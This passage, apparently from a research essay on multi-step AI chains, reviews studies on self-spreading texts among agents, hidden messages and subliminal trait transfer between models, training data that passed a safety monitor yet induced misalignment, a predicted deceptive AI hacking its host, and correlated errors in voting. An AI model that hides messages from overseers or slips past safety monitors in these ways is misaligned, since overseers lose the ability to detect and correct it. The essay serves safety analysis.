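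Just one paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas made them almost completely immune, and the researchers' search found no text that overcame the warning. Some warned agents even persuaded the agent carrying such a text to delete it. Having work to do also helped, mainly because it distracted carriers from spreading their texts. The researchers' usual search failed to produce a text that spread on a small social network they built for agents. They also found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real network for agents, although people had tried. More capable models tended to resist harmful causes better, but there were exceptions. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass them on even when they were in its own instructions.

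These results seem mildly reassuring for the dam. Each predicted engineer has a definite job, writes one report and has no standing instructions to rewrite. The planted texts also tended to dwell on consciousness, persistence and science fiction, which would baffle a real engineer. If a report full of such material did any damage, it would be by suggesting that an AI wrote it.

But some of the resistance probably comes from training an assistant to refuse suspicious requests, which a pure predictor hasn't had. When the predictor is predicting what an engineer would write, a warning helps only as much as it would help a real engineer. Ordinary pressure from an impatient client is also much harder to recognise than an instruction to copy a strange text.

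Reading the reports for signs of manipulation may not be enough either. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracked language models' beliefs in simulated social networks and found that many belief changes left no sign in what the models wrote. The networks were small, with 18 to 42 members, and the study used only two random seeds.

### What a hidden message needs

Sending a hidden message deliberately requires a reason. A predictor estimating an engineer's report has no such reason, because engineers rarely put secret codes in their reports. It could have one if it were predicting an author who does, such as a hostile AI posing as an engineer. A text can also carry a hidden influence that nobody intended, just as an accent can reveal where someone grew up.

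The writer and reader also need a shared code. Two calls to a predictor can't agree on one beforehand, as human spies can, but both use the same weights. They therefore have the same associations and would tend to arrive at the same code, much as two copies of one person, separated without warning in a strange city, might guess where the other would wait.

The text must also have enough room for the hidden message. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) used a story of 20 sentences, each with 10 interchangeable wordings. That gives 10^20 versions, enough to encode about 66 bits, or a message of 14 letters. Telling the sixth engineer to approve or reject takes one bit, so even a very short report has room for it.

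Getting a hidden message through the hand-offs is much harder, because the engineers in between choose their own words. If the third engineer retold that 20-sentence story by picking wordings at random, only about two sentences would keep the original wording. The message survives only if it is in something people copy, such as a number, or if each engineer puts it back in. The second is easy if the engineers are all secretly the same hostile author, but very unlikely if they are what they seem to be.

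### Influence through reading alone

Boix-Adsera and Tessler showed how much a model's answer can depend on wording with no relevant meaning. They gave Qwen3-8B six sentences about a woman on a walk, then asked it whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. The model answered "yes" 6% of the time. When they replaced each sentence with a chosen paraphrase, it answered "yes" 99.93% of the time.

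They found the paraphrases by testing thousands of random versions and fitting a simple sum:

log-odds of "yes" = baseline + effect of sentence 1 + … + effect of sentence 6.

The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rose by about 10, from −2.8 to 7.3. If the six sentences contributed equally, a reader couldn't single out one as responsible for the change. Each would have multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 5.3. Changing one sentence would have raised the model's probability of a "yes" from 6% to 25%, and changing two would have raised it to 64%.

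The effect also occurs in larger models. When asked whether it was conscious, Claude Sonnet 5 answered "no" in every test run after one irrelevant list of ten animals and "yes" in every run after a different list. A similar change of list raised Gemini 3 Flash's preference for the number 5 over 7 from 1% to 99%.

There are reasons for caution in applying these results to a chain. The study's questions have no agreed answer or hardly matter, whereas a sliding calculation has a right answer. The sixth engineer's overall recommendation is more like those questions, so it is probably more vulnerable than the calculation. Such strong effects should also very rarely arise by accident. Across the models tested without written reasoning, the gap between the two extreme prompts was about ten times the typical variation among random ones, and Boix-Adsera and Tessler had to run a large search to find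 those extremes. They raise secret communication between agents only as a theoretical possibility.

They say that paraphrasing may be an unreliable defence, because in preliminary tests the effects of their cues could persist when the surrounding text was paraphrased. Paraphrasing the cues themselves is a different test. It should remove an effect that depends on the original wording, but it would leave a list of animals intact.

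Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether a hidden influence can survive several hand-offs along a chain of six copies of Qwen2.5-7B. They told the first copy to love a particular three-digit number and to spread that love. They had picked numbers that, for no obvious reason, made this model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. After the conversation, they asked each copy for its favourite animal. They discarded the few runs in which any copy had mentioned the target animal during the conversation.

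When the numbers were linked to lions, the first copy named a lion on average 427 times as often as usual, and the sixth 3.1 times as often. Much of this increase was unrelated to the link, because conversations about random numbers also made the copies name lions more often. Compared with random numbers, the linked numbers raised the rate 20-fold in the first copy and about two-fold in the sixth. Across ten animals, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for nearly all in the first three copies but for only three animals in the last.

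The researchers then tried numbers linked to more or less truthful answers in a chain of three copies of the model. On a test of common misconceptions, the two sets of numbers produced average scores one percentage point apart in the first copy and 0.4 points apart in the third. The model scored 78.7% with a neutral prompt but between 70.8% and 74.2% after conversations about either set, so discussing numbers at all did more harm than the choice of set. In a practical chain, irrelevant conversation in the input looks like a bigger problem than hidden messages.

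The number itself was also visible throughout, and only its connection with lions was hidden. An engineer's sudden interest in a three-digit number would attract attention. A hidden message in a real report would need a less conspicuous carrier, such as a drilling depth that an engineer has reason to repeat.

### Does one predictor supply the code?

Using the same predictor throughout the chain seems to matter a great deal for arbitrary codes such as lucky numbers. Weckbecker and colleagues point out that the number linked to an animal depends on the model. In a mixed chain, other models might copy the enthusiasm for the number, but they would not connect it with the animal.

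Some codes also work on models they weren't designed for. When Boix-Adsera and Tessler tried prompts designed for one model on another, the prompts shifted both models in the same direction for most pairs, especially within a family. Lists of animals transferred best, while only some rewordings transferred. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that some cues may reflect real, weak associations that many models learn. For example, one list that made a model more willing to cause harm included "wasp" and "viper", animals that other models might also associate with harm. Replacing the predictor at every other step would therefore break some codes and leave others working.

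A writer that shares a code with its reader may also be unable to use it on purpose. Weckbecker and colleagues found their numbers by trying all thousand, which a model writing one report has no opportunity to do. But using the same predictor as writer and reader is enough for a preference to leak by accident, even if the writer can't identify the numbers that carry it. If text about lions makes the predictor slightly more likely to write a certain number, and reading that number makes it slightly more likely to write about lions, a preference for lions passes from writer to reader.

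### Subliminal learning

The best-known case of such leakage involves training. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest, without the cat instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says the cat.

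*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect in eight new kinds of training task, after using both fixed rules and GPT-4.1 to remove any reference to the trait. So the hidden influence isn't limited to lists of numbers.

Subliminal learning seems fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their student models with LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Without training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, this rose to 50.4% under the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt. They found no subliminal learning in Llama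 3.1.

Whether LoRA is responsible is still disputed. According to the title of a July 2026 LessWrong post cited in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the effect appears at every size of LoRA addition, given enough data and the right learning rate. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer varies by model and trait, and that training on a neutral teacher's data can also shift a model's preferences. Some apparent messages may therefore be ordinary side effects of training.

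Numbers can change a model's preferences even without a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used truly random numbers and changed a model's favourite animal by choosing which of them to leave out of its training. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs that followed the same recipe. This suggests that the code is more a set of accidental connections inside one model than a language that two models share.

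Subliminal learning in the original sense requires training, so it can't happen in a chain that only passes reports along. Text that a model only reads has a related effect, as the experiments with paraphrases and lucky numbers show, but this effect ends when the text leaves the input, whereas training builds it into the weights.

Imitative amplification, which repeatedly trains a model on answers written with its own help, therefore looks more exposed to the transfer of hidden traits than a plain chain. The teacher and student are closely related, and the model answers questions in much the same format during training and use. Nief and colleagues usually found the strongest transfer when the formats were similar. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* offers one partial remedy, a way to detect and block the transfer without harming task performance. *On Mitigation of Subliminal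 Learning in Large Language Models* reports another, a training method that suppresses the hidden trait and keeps more of the intended learning than the alternatives tested.

Screening the answers before training on them helps but can't guarantee safety. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a Claude model, when told to try and given many attempts, could write training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

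## Why steps made by one predictor fail together

Steps can fail together even when no error passes from one to another. Suppose the operator at the dam wants more than one opinion on the rock and asks for three predicted engineers, who never see each other's reports. All three put the friction coefficient at 0.8. One predictor wrote all three reports, and whatever led it to 0.8 the first time was probably still there the second and third times, so their agreement is less reassuring than the owner thinks.

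Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if the steps failed independently. In a chain or tree, four things can cause this:

- The steps use the same model weights. If the model has a false belief about how clay behaves under load, that belief can turn up in any report that mentions clay.
- The steps may share a prompt. If the operator's instructions call the rock granite and it is really schist, every engineer starts from the same mistake.
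- The steps may share upstream text. The fifth and sixth engineers both rely on the fourth's safety factor.
- The question may be hard for everyone, so that engineers from six different firms would also get it wrong.

Random sampling only partly prevents steps made by one predictor from failing together. If the predictor usually writes 0.6 and occasionally 0.8, a few more runs will show that 0.8 was a fluke. But if it writes 0.8 nearly every time, more runs will mostly repeat the 0.8.

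### Three voters and a trap

Let three voters each be wrong 5% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Now suppose that 4% of questions contain a trap that catches all three voters. If each voter is still wrong 5% of the time overall, it is wrong on about 1% of the other questions. The majority fails on every trap question and almost never on the rest, so it is wrong about 4% of the time. Voting now removes about a fifth of the errors instead of six-sevenths. A thousand voters would also be wrong about 4% of the time, because the trap would catch them all.

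Agreement is also much weaker evidence that an answer is right. When three independent voters agree, they are wrong about one time in 7,000, but with the traps this rises to about one time in 24.

A common way to summarise this dependence is the effective number of independent voters,

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number of voters and ρ is the correlation between two voters' errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. With correlation, the variance is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, and the effective number is how many independent errors would average out equally well. For example, 100 voters with ρ = 0.3 count as 100/30.7, or about three. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a million such voters count as only 3.3. In the trap example, ρ is about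 0.79 and the three voters count as 1.2.

This formula describes averages, so it doesn't always hold for majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who all copy one common answer with probability ρ and otherwise answer independently. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time and ρ = 0.3, a majority of 101 voters is wrong about 6% of the time. The effective number is about three, and a majority of three independent voters would be wrong about 10% of the time, so the effective number overstates this group's error rate.

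Correlated errors limit how far voting can lower the error rate. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates this limit for voters who are right 80% of the time, using correlations measured between open-weight models from different families. Even with infinitely many voters, the majority's error rate is still between 21% and 90% of a single voter's, or about 4% to 18%.

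### Failing together can help a chain

A chain in which nobody corrects errors succeeds only if every step is right, whereas a vote succeeds if most voters are right. The chain therefore succeeds more often when the errors in its steps fall on the same few cases.

If six engineers are each wrong on 5% of dams and their errors are independent, at least one of them is wrong on 26% of dams. If instead 4% of dams are so unusual that all six engineers are certain to be wrong, and each is independently wrong on about 1% of the others, at least one is wrong on only 10% of dams. The engineers make the same number of errors in both cases, but in the second the errors fall on fewer dams.

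Maloyan (2026) gives a general version of this in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. If the errors are positively associated, which roughly means that failures at some steps never make failures at others less likely, the chain fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n. This is the failure probability for n independent steps that each fail with probability ε.

With two steps, any positive correlation between failures lowers the chance that at least one step fails, compared with independent steps. With three or more, positive correlation between every pair doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three steps each fail on 10% of questions, all three fail together on 1.2%, and no two fail together otherwise. Each pair then fails together on 1.2% of questions, slightly more than the 1% expected by chance. Yet at least one step fails on 27.6% of questions, compared with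 27.1% under independence. This example is contrived and the effect is tiny. A common cause that makes every step less reliable at once, such as a hard question, does lower the chance that at least one step fails.

The benefit depends on each step's error rate staying fixed, and shared upstream text usually changes it. If the fourth engineer is wrong because the third was, the fourth has made an error they would otherwise have avoided.

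Correlation also makes errors harder to correct. Suppose 5% of reports contain a fault and the next engineer catches 60% of them, leaving 2% of reports faulty. If four in five faults come from blind spots that every predicted engineer shares, the next engineer catches none of those and 60% of the rest, so 4.4% of reports stay faulty. Although correlation helps a chain that never corrects anything, it hurts one that relies on later engineers to notice mistakes.

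Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar issue about running many predictions in parallel. If each run has an independent probability p of predicting a deceptive AI, the operator should expect the first such prediction after about 1/p runs. At p = 1%, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of including at least one.

But the 1% might only reflect the operator's ignorance. The predictor may already have information, which the operator lacks, that settles whether deceptive AIs are likely in the world it is predicting. Then either all hundred runs are safe or all hundred are unsafe, and the chance of any unsafe run stays at 1% however many runs there are. If the predictor lacks that information too, each run is a fresh draw and the risk builds up as before.

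Correlated runs are therefore better when a single hostile report could do serious damage. But they make it harder for the operator to spot a hostile report by comparing it with the others, because when one comes from a hostile author, all hundred do.

### Asking one model again

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much one model's errors have in common. They used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. Fifteen open-weight models answered 529 of these problems, about 350 times each. The researchers measured every error in orders of magnitude and split it into the model's average error on that problem, which all its answers share, and the random deviation of the individual answer from that average.

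In the median model, the shared part made up 91% of the variance, so thirty answers from one model count as about 1.1 independent answers. Combining thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each problem, the error would have fallen by 74–79%. Raising the temperature, which makes the models choose words more randomly, changed the error by about 1% at most.

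For any given problem, the draws were independent, so one high answer did not make the next more likely to be high. But they all scattered around the same wrong value. This is why the three engineers' agreement on 0.8 is such weak evidence, even if the operator sampled each report separately.

The same data give some evidence of two other causes. Some models had answered under two versions of the instructions, and answers produced under the same version erred together. This effect accounted for up to 11% of the variance in six models. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let models read each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds. Reading the same text reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

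When answers can't be averaged and the operator has to pick one, repeated sampling favours the answer the model gives most often. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats this as the main limit on repeated draws from a single model. For example, if a model gives the wrong one of two possible answers 60% of the time, a majority of 101 draws will be wrong about 98% of the time.

Unlike these tests, a chain has steps that do different tasks, so we also need to know whether an unlucky draw for the second engineer makes one more likely for the fifth. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for this effect by having small models answer sets of benchmark questions 30 to 100 times. When every answer had its own random seed (the number that determines the sampler's random choices), Ali found no tendency for particular questions to go right or wrong together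 across passes.

The tendency appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. With shared examples, Llama-3-8B copied the examples' answer letters. With a shared seed, the same random number could favour the letter B in many questions at once. An operator can easily avoid the shared-seed problem by using a new seed for each step.

This doesn't rule out errors shared by every pass. Each pass uses the same model, so if it had learned something false about clay, it would make the same errors every time, and comparing passes would never reveal them. The test could also miss small clusters of related questions.

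### Does a different model help?

Switching to a model with different weights may not prevent shared errors, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

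The random baseline is probably too low because exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so part of the agreement must come from the questions. But this doesn't easily explain why some pairs of models agreed so much more than others. Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for those factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

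Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, even if their errors are independent. So the measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

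which is zero for independent models and one for complete agreement. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account.

The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity between models rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that question difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, so base models from different companies may be somewhat more independent than the assistants used in most experiments.

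More recent models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave five open-weight models two styles of prompt each, making ten judges, and had each judge choose the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Judges with the same prompt style were no more correlated than judges with different styles, so rewording the prompt didn't make the errors more independent.

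Hossain and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how hard the open-weight judges found each question barely changed the correlations among the leading models. That adjustment may miss questions that are hard only for very capable models, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

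Pairs of one leading model and one open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. But this independence comes partly from using worse judges. On the same 400 questions, five open-weight judges counted as 2.8 independent judges, and their majority was right 70.5% of the time. The three leading models counted as only 1.4 but were right 93.3% of the time. An operator who chose predictors by their effective number alone would pick the less accurate group.

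Judging by the Fermi problems, using different models helps only modestly. The errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Thirty answers from thirty equally good models would therefore be worth about 1.7 independent answers, compared with 1.1 for thirty answers from one model.

### Different names, similar people

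An operator could have the same predictor predict a different person at each step. This would avoid the monoculture of HCH if the predicted people really thought differently.

Simulated surveys suggest that when one model answers for many people, its answers may not vary as much as theirs would. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) describes earlier work in which Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT the profiles of real American survey respondents. The simulated answers could reproduce average opinions, but they varied much less than the real ones.

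Qi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B profiles of voters from three presidential elections, listing each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. They asked each model five times how each person had voted. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of people, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Both models were right about 85% of the time for the 2020 election, and repeating the question left their errors for racial groups essentially unchanged.

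Giving the same answer every time isn't necessarily a mistake. If 70% of people with a certain profile voted for one candidate, that candidate is the best single guess every time. But a pure predictor should choose the other candidate in about 30% of runs. An operator who asks for several engineers wants this kind of variety, and an assistant that always gives its best guess will produce the same engineer each time.

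The models also exaggerated some differences between groups. In Claude's simulated electorate, the gap between men's and women's votes was about three times as large as the real one. Given only a voter's gender, Claude gave the same answer in all 20 attempts, so every simulated man voted for one candidate and every simulated woman for the other. If the same thing happens with simulated engineers, a cautious one and a bold one might both be caricatures, and ten cautious ones might all give the same answers.

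Open-ended writing shows a similar lack of variety, though researchers disagree about how large the effect is. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8. Different models also gave similar replies. When asked for a metaphor about time, most wrote that time is a river, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success.

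Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the 0.8 threshold is too easy to pass. Even when two replies to the same request expressed different ideas, 20–32% of such pairs scored above it, presumably because they shared a topic and a format. Pairs in the original study passed two to three times as often, so the low threshold doesn't explain all the repetition. But the original study had no human replies for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time may well choose rivers too.

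Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied. This could help an operator who wants engineers to consider different ways the dam could fail. But their errors could still be correlated, since two engineers can worry about different parts of the dam and share the same false belief about clay.

### People make the same mistakes too

Human workers wouldn't fail independently either. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several people separately write the same program, and the system uses the output that most of the versions produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with this again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

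In the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

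Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. No program failed on as many as 1% of inputs. Even if all of them had, and their failures had been independent, the chance of eight failing on the same input anywhere in a million tests would have been only about one in 5,000.

Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, because people tend to make the same mistakes on hard problems even when they work alone, such as mishandling boundary conditions, the cases at the edge of what a rule covers. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. They also shared a specification, much as predicted engineers share a prompt, though the researchers had rewritten it to remove known ambiguities. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment,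 and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

So separate people can all get a hard question wrong, just as separate calls to a model can. The difference seems to be one of degree, and forecasting gives a rough idea of its size. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At those rates, three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters and three people as about two. The comparison isn't exact, because the human range comes from other research with different questions. An event that surprises everyone will also raise the correlation in either group.

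Dividing work among people can still expose errors. Ought (2020) tested this with short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument and never saw the review. Participants who judged a claim without a supporting argument did no better than chance. Those who judged the steps of arguments one or two levels deep did better across a range of settings, and could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones. Ought calls the analysis exploratory and acknowledges limitations in its methods.

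These results offer some hope for factored cognition, since people who each knew very little could find flaws in an argument together. But the participants mostly had to judge each step by whether it seemed plausible. A believable misquote of the review could get past all of them, however differently they thought, because none of them had the review to check.

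## Catching bad steps by repetition, voting and comparison

Engineers who build computers from unreliable parts can run each calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each run independently has a small probability ε of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability about 3ε². Tripling the computation thus reduces a 1% error rate to about 0.03%.

Doing the same with predicted engineers is harder, because they write reports instead of numbers and a single predictor produces all the reports. In 2016 Paul Christiano described this problem as reliability amplification, a companion to security amplification. The aim is to use an agent that usually behaves well to build one that misbehaves much less often.

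### Three agents and a vote

Christiano needed this because a combination of agents is more capable than a single agent but less reliable. Suppose each agent goes wrong 1% of the time, ten of them work on one problem, and any bad contribution ruins the result. The combination then goes wrong about 10% of the time. Building a larger system out of ten such combinations raises the failure rate further, and after a few rounds failure is nearly certain.

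His remedy starts by drawing three agents at random. They talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If each agent has a chance ε = 1% of being bad, all three are good 97% of the time, and the result should be good too. Two or three are bad about 0.03% of the time, and Christiano counts those cases as failures. In the remaining 2.9%, one agent is bad and two are good, so the scheme's value depends on the chance q that the bad proposal wins. The overall error rate is about 3qε + 3ε².

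| Chance that one bad proposal beats two good ones (q) | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| One in three (picking at random) | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.32% |
| 1% | 0.06% |
| 0 | 0.03% |

The error falls from ε to the order of ε², as hoped, only in the last row. Christiano called that the best case and thought the error would more likely shrink by some constant factor. That could still be enough, because the scheme can be repeated by replacing each of the three voters with a group of three.

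But the gain also has to outweigh the damage from combining agents. With ten groups working on a problem and q = 0, an initial error rate of 1% falls to 0.03% per group and 0.3% for the whole, which is a clear improvement. An initial rate of 5% falls to 0.7% per group but rises to 7% for the whole, which is worse than one agent alone. So even the ideal scheme needs fairly reliable agents.

### Trying the scheme on the dam

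The good agents have to recognise good proposals. Suppose three predicted engineers assess the rock. Two write that they have no core tests and can't be sure of the friction coefficient, and the third reports the invented survey of fourteen boreholes. The third report looks like the best work, and the two honest engineers may well approve it. In that case q is above one in three and the vote has made things worse. If the third engineer had instead made a mistake in the sliding calculation, the other two could catch it by redoing the sum, and q would be close to zero.

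They also have to agree on one of many acceptable answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent picking among the hundred at random. If agents with different good answers can't agree, there may be no way to get the error below 1%. The final recommendation at the dam poses a similar problem. One engineer might want drains under the dam before the water rises, another steel anchors, and a third a smaller rise. A vote that counts only identical answers would end in a three-way tie, even if one of the plans were dangerous. Approval voting helps because an engineer can support someone else's plan. But the engineer has to understand it first, which takes time away from their own work. Christiano wasn't sure this loss could be made up.

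The agents' abilities have to be roughly balanced. Two humans deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably end up doing what it wanted. Even if its own proposal lost, it could steer the group towards an honest proposal with a flaw too subtle for the humans to see. If each agent has a small chance ε of being bad, the chance of at least one bad agent among three is about 3ε. So if the predictor writes as a hidden AI in one run out of a hundred, using three authors who read each other's work could raise the risk from 1% to nearly 3%, and the operator may be safer with a single report.

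When a task involves several decisions, the group must also be able to continue after one agent fails. Suppose the engineers vote to raise the water in stages, following a plan by one of them, who knows which instrument readings should stop the work. If that engineer fails at the next decision, the others can't continue without knowing the plan. Christiano's answer is that the agents must build a shared version of whatever each had in mind. This should be easier in a chain of predicted humans than in most systems, because a later step has only the written text anyway. The operator can give the winning report to all three engineers, although they will then share any fault in it.

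### Bad luck and bad questions

One commenter objected that the scheme relies on independent results and that combining three identical agents doesn't help. Christiano replied that a benign agent, in his sense, has to be benign on all inputs, so ε is the chance of drawing a bad agent and doesn't depend on the question. If every agent would fail on the same question, none of them is benign, and the problem falls under security amplification.

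Another commenter pointed out that voting does harm on questions the agent usually gets wrong, and wondered what besides particular questions would cause failures. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of having an irresistible urge to watch the world burn one day in a million. A large group of copies would very rarely contain more than one with that urge.

Repetition is good at catching chance errors, such as a stray 0.8 for the friction coefficient, but not a false belief that every run shares. The same is true when the predictor writes a step as if its author were an AI. An unlucky phrase early in one report might lead the predictor to write like a chatbot, and comparison with the other two reports would reveal the difference. But if the machine-like passages are in the upstream report, all three engineers read them, so all three reports may be affected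 and comparing them may not reveal the problem.

Manipulative text is harder to guard against, because the other voters read it when they deliberate. A report that calls cautious engineers timid could sway those voters as well as the one that wrote it. Voting without discussion avoids this, but then voters can't explain to each other what is wrong with a proposal. A hidden message is worse in one respect, since voters can't object to something they don't notice, and voters with the same weights may all respond to it in the same way. If a step produces a number, the operator can largely avoid both problems by comparing only the numbers.

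Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a majority vote over similar runs could make it much safer to run many predictions, because one prediction of a malign AI would no longer decide the result. They add that this works only if a single such prediction isn't itself catastrophic. It might be if, for example, the model predicts that the AI would try to hack the computers it is running on. The harm would then come before anybody counted the votes, and every extra run would add another chance of harm.

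### A million steps without an error

The most impressive success for voting so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4.1-mini solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position.

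For each move, the researchers sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this probability to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, that chance is almost zero with k = 1, about 35% with k = 2, and 99.9% with k = 3. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains remain practical. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and got every move right.

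The researchers also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long answers barely changed the average error rate because they were rare, but it reduced correlated errors. If errors had been independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Both were wrong on far more moves when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, and on fewer when they discarded those answers.

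One move took 18 votes to decide. In the wrong answers among the published samples, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk when it was really disk 2, and put disk 13 on that peg. One sample had the 13 at the start of the list and another had it at the end. Since only identical answers counted together, this split the votes for a single mistake. The right answer kept pulling further ahead with more samples, but a misreading like this could compete more strongly if it were written the same way each time.

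The puzzle suits voting unusually well, because the input contains everything needed to solve it and only one answer is right. The fourth engineer's sliding calculation is similar, and voting should catch most arithmetic slips there. Voting won't help with the friction coefficient, because the input doesn't contain the true value.

In a preliminary extension, agents also proposed ways to split a multiplication, and other agents voted on the proposals and on how to combine the parts. This is close to Ought's multiplication tree with a vote at every node. The system solved all the five-digit problems in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones.

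### When the model usually gets a step wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried similar voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a single row. These are GPT-5.2's success rates, also with a lead of three votes.

| Pieces in each block | Moves | No voting | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
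| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting nearly always worked with 16 pieces and never with 15, so length isn't the main problem. The model got most moves right almost every time but got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time, and voting made it almost certain to fail on those moves. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspicious answers would fix this, since a confidently wrong answer can be short and well formatted.

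Their lookahead method has the model answer several times and accepts the move if all the answers match. Otherwise, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and the one before it, and the system votes on what those predictions imply for the current move. Looking ahead helps because a bad move can look fine by itself but cause obvious trouble two moves later.

The alarm works when the model's answers to a difficult move vary, but not when the model reliably makes the same mistake. If it makes the same mistake 60% of the time, all 15 answers will be wrong in about one case in 2,000. If it makes the mistake 99% of the time, all 15 will be wrong in 86% of cases, and the system will accept the move without looking ahead.

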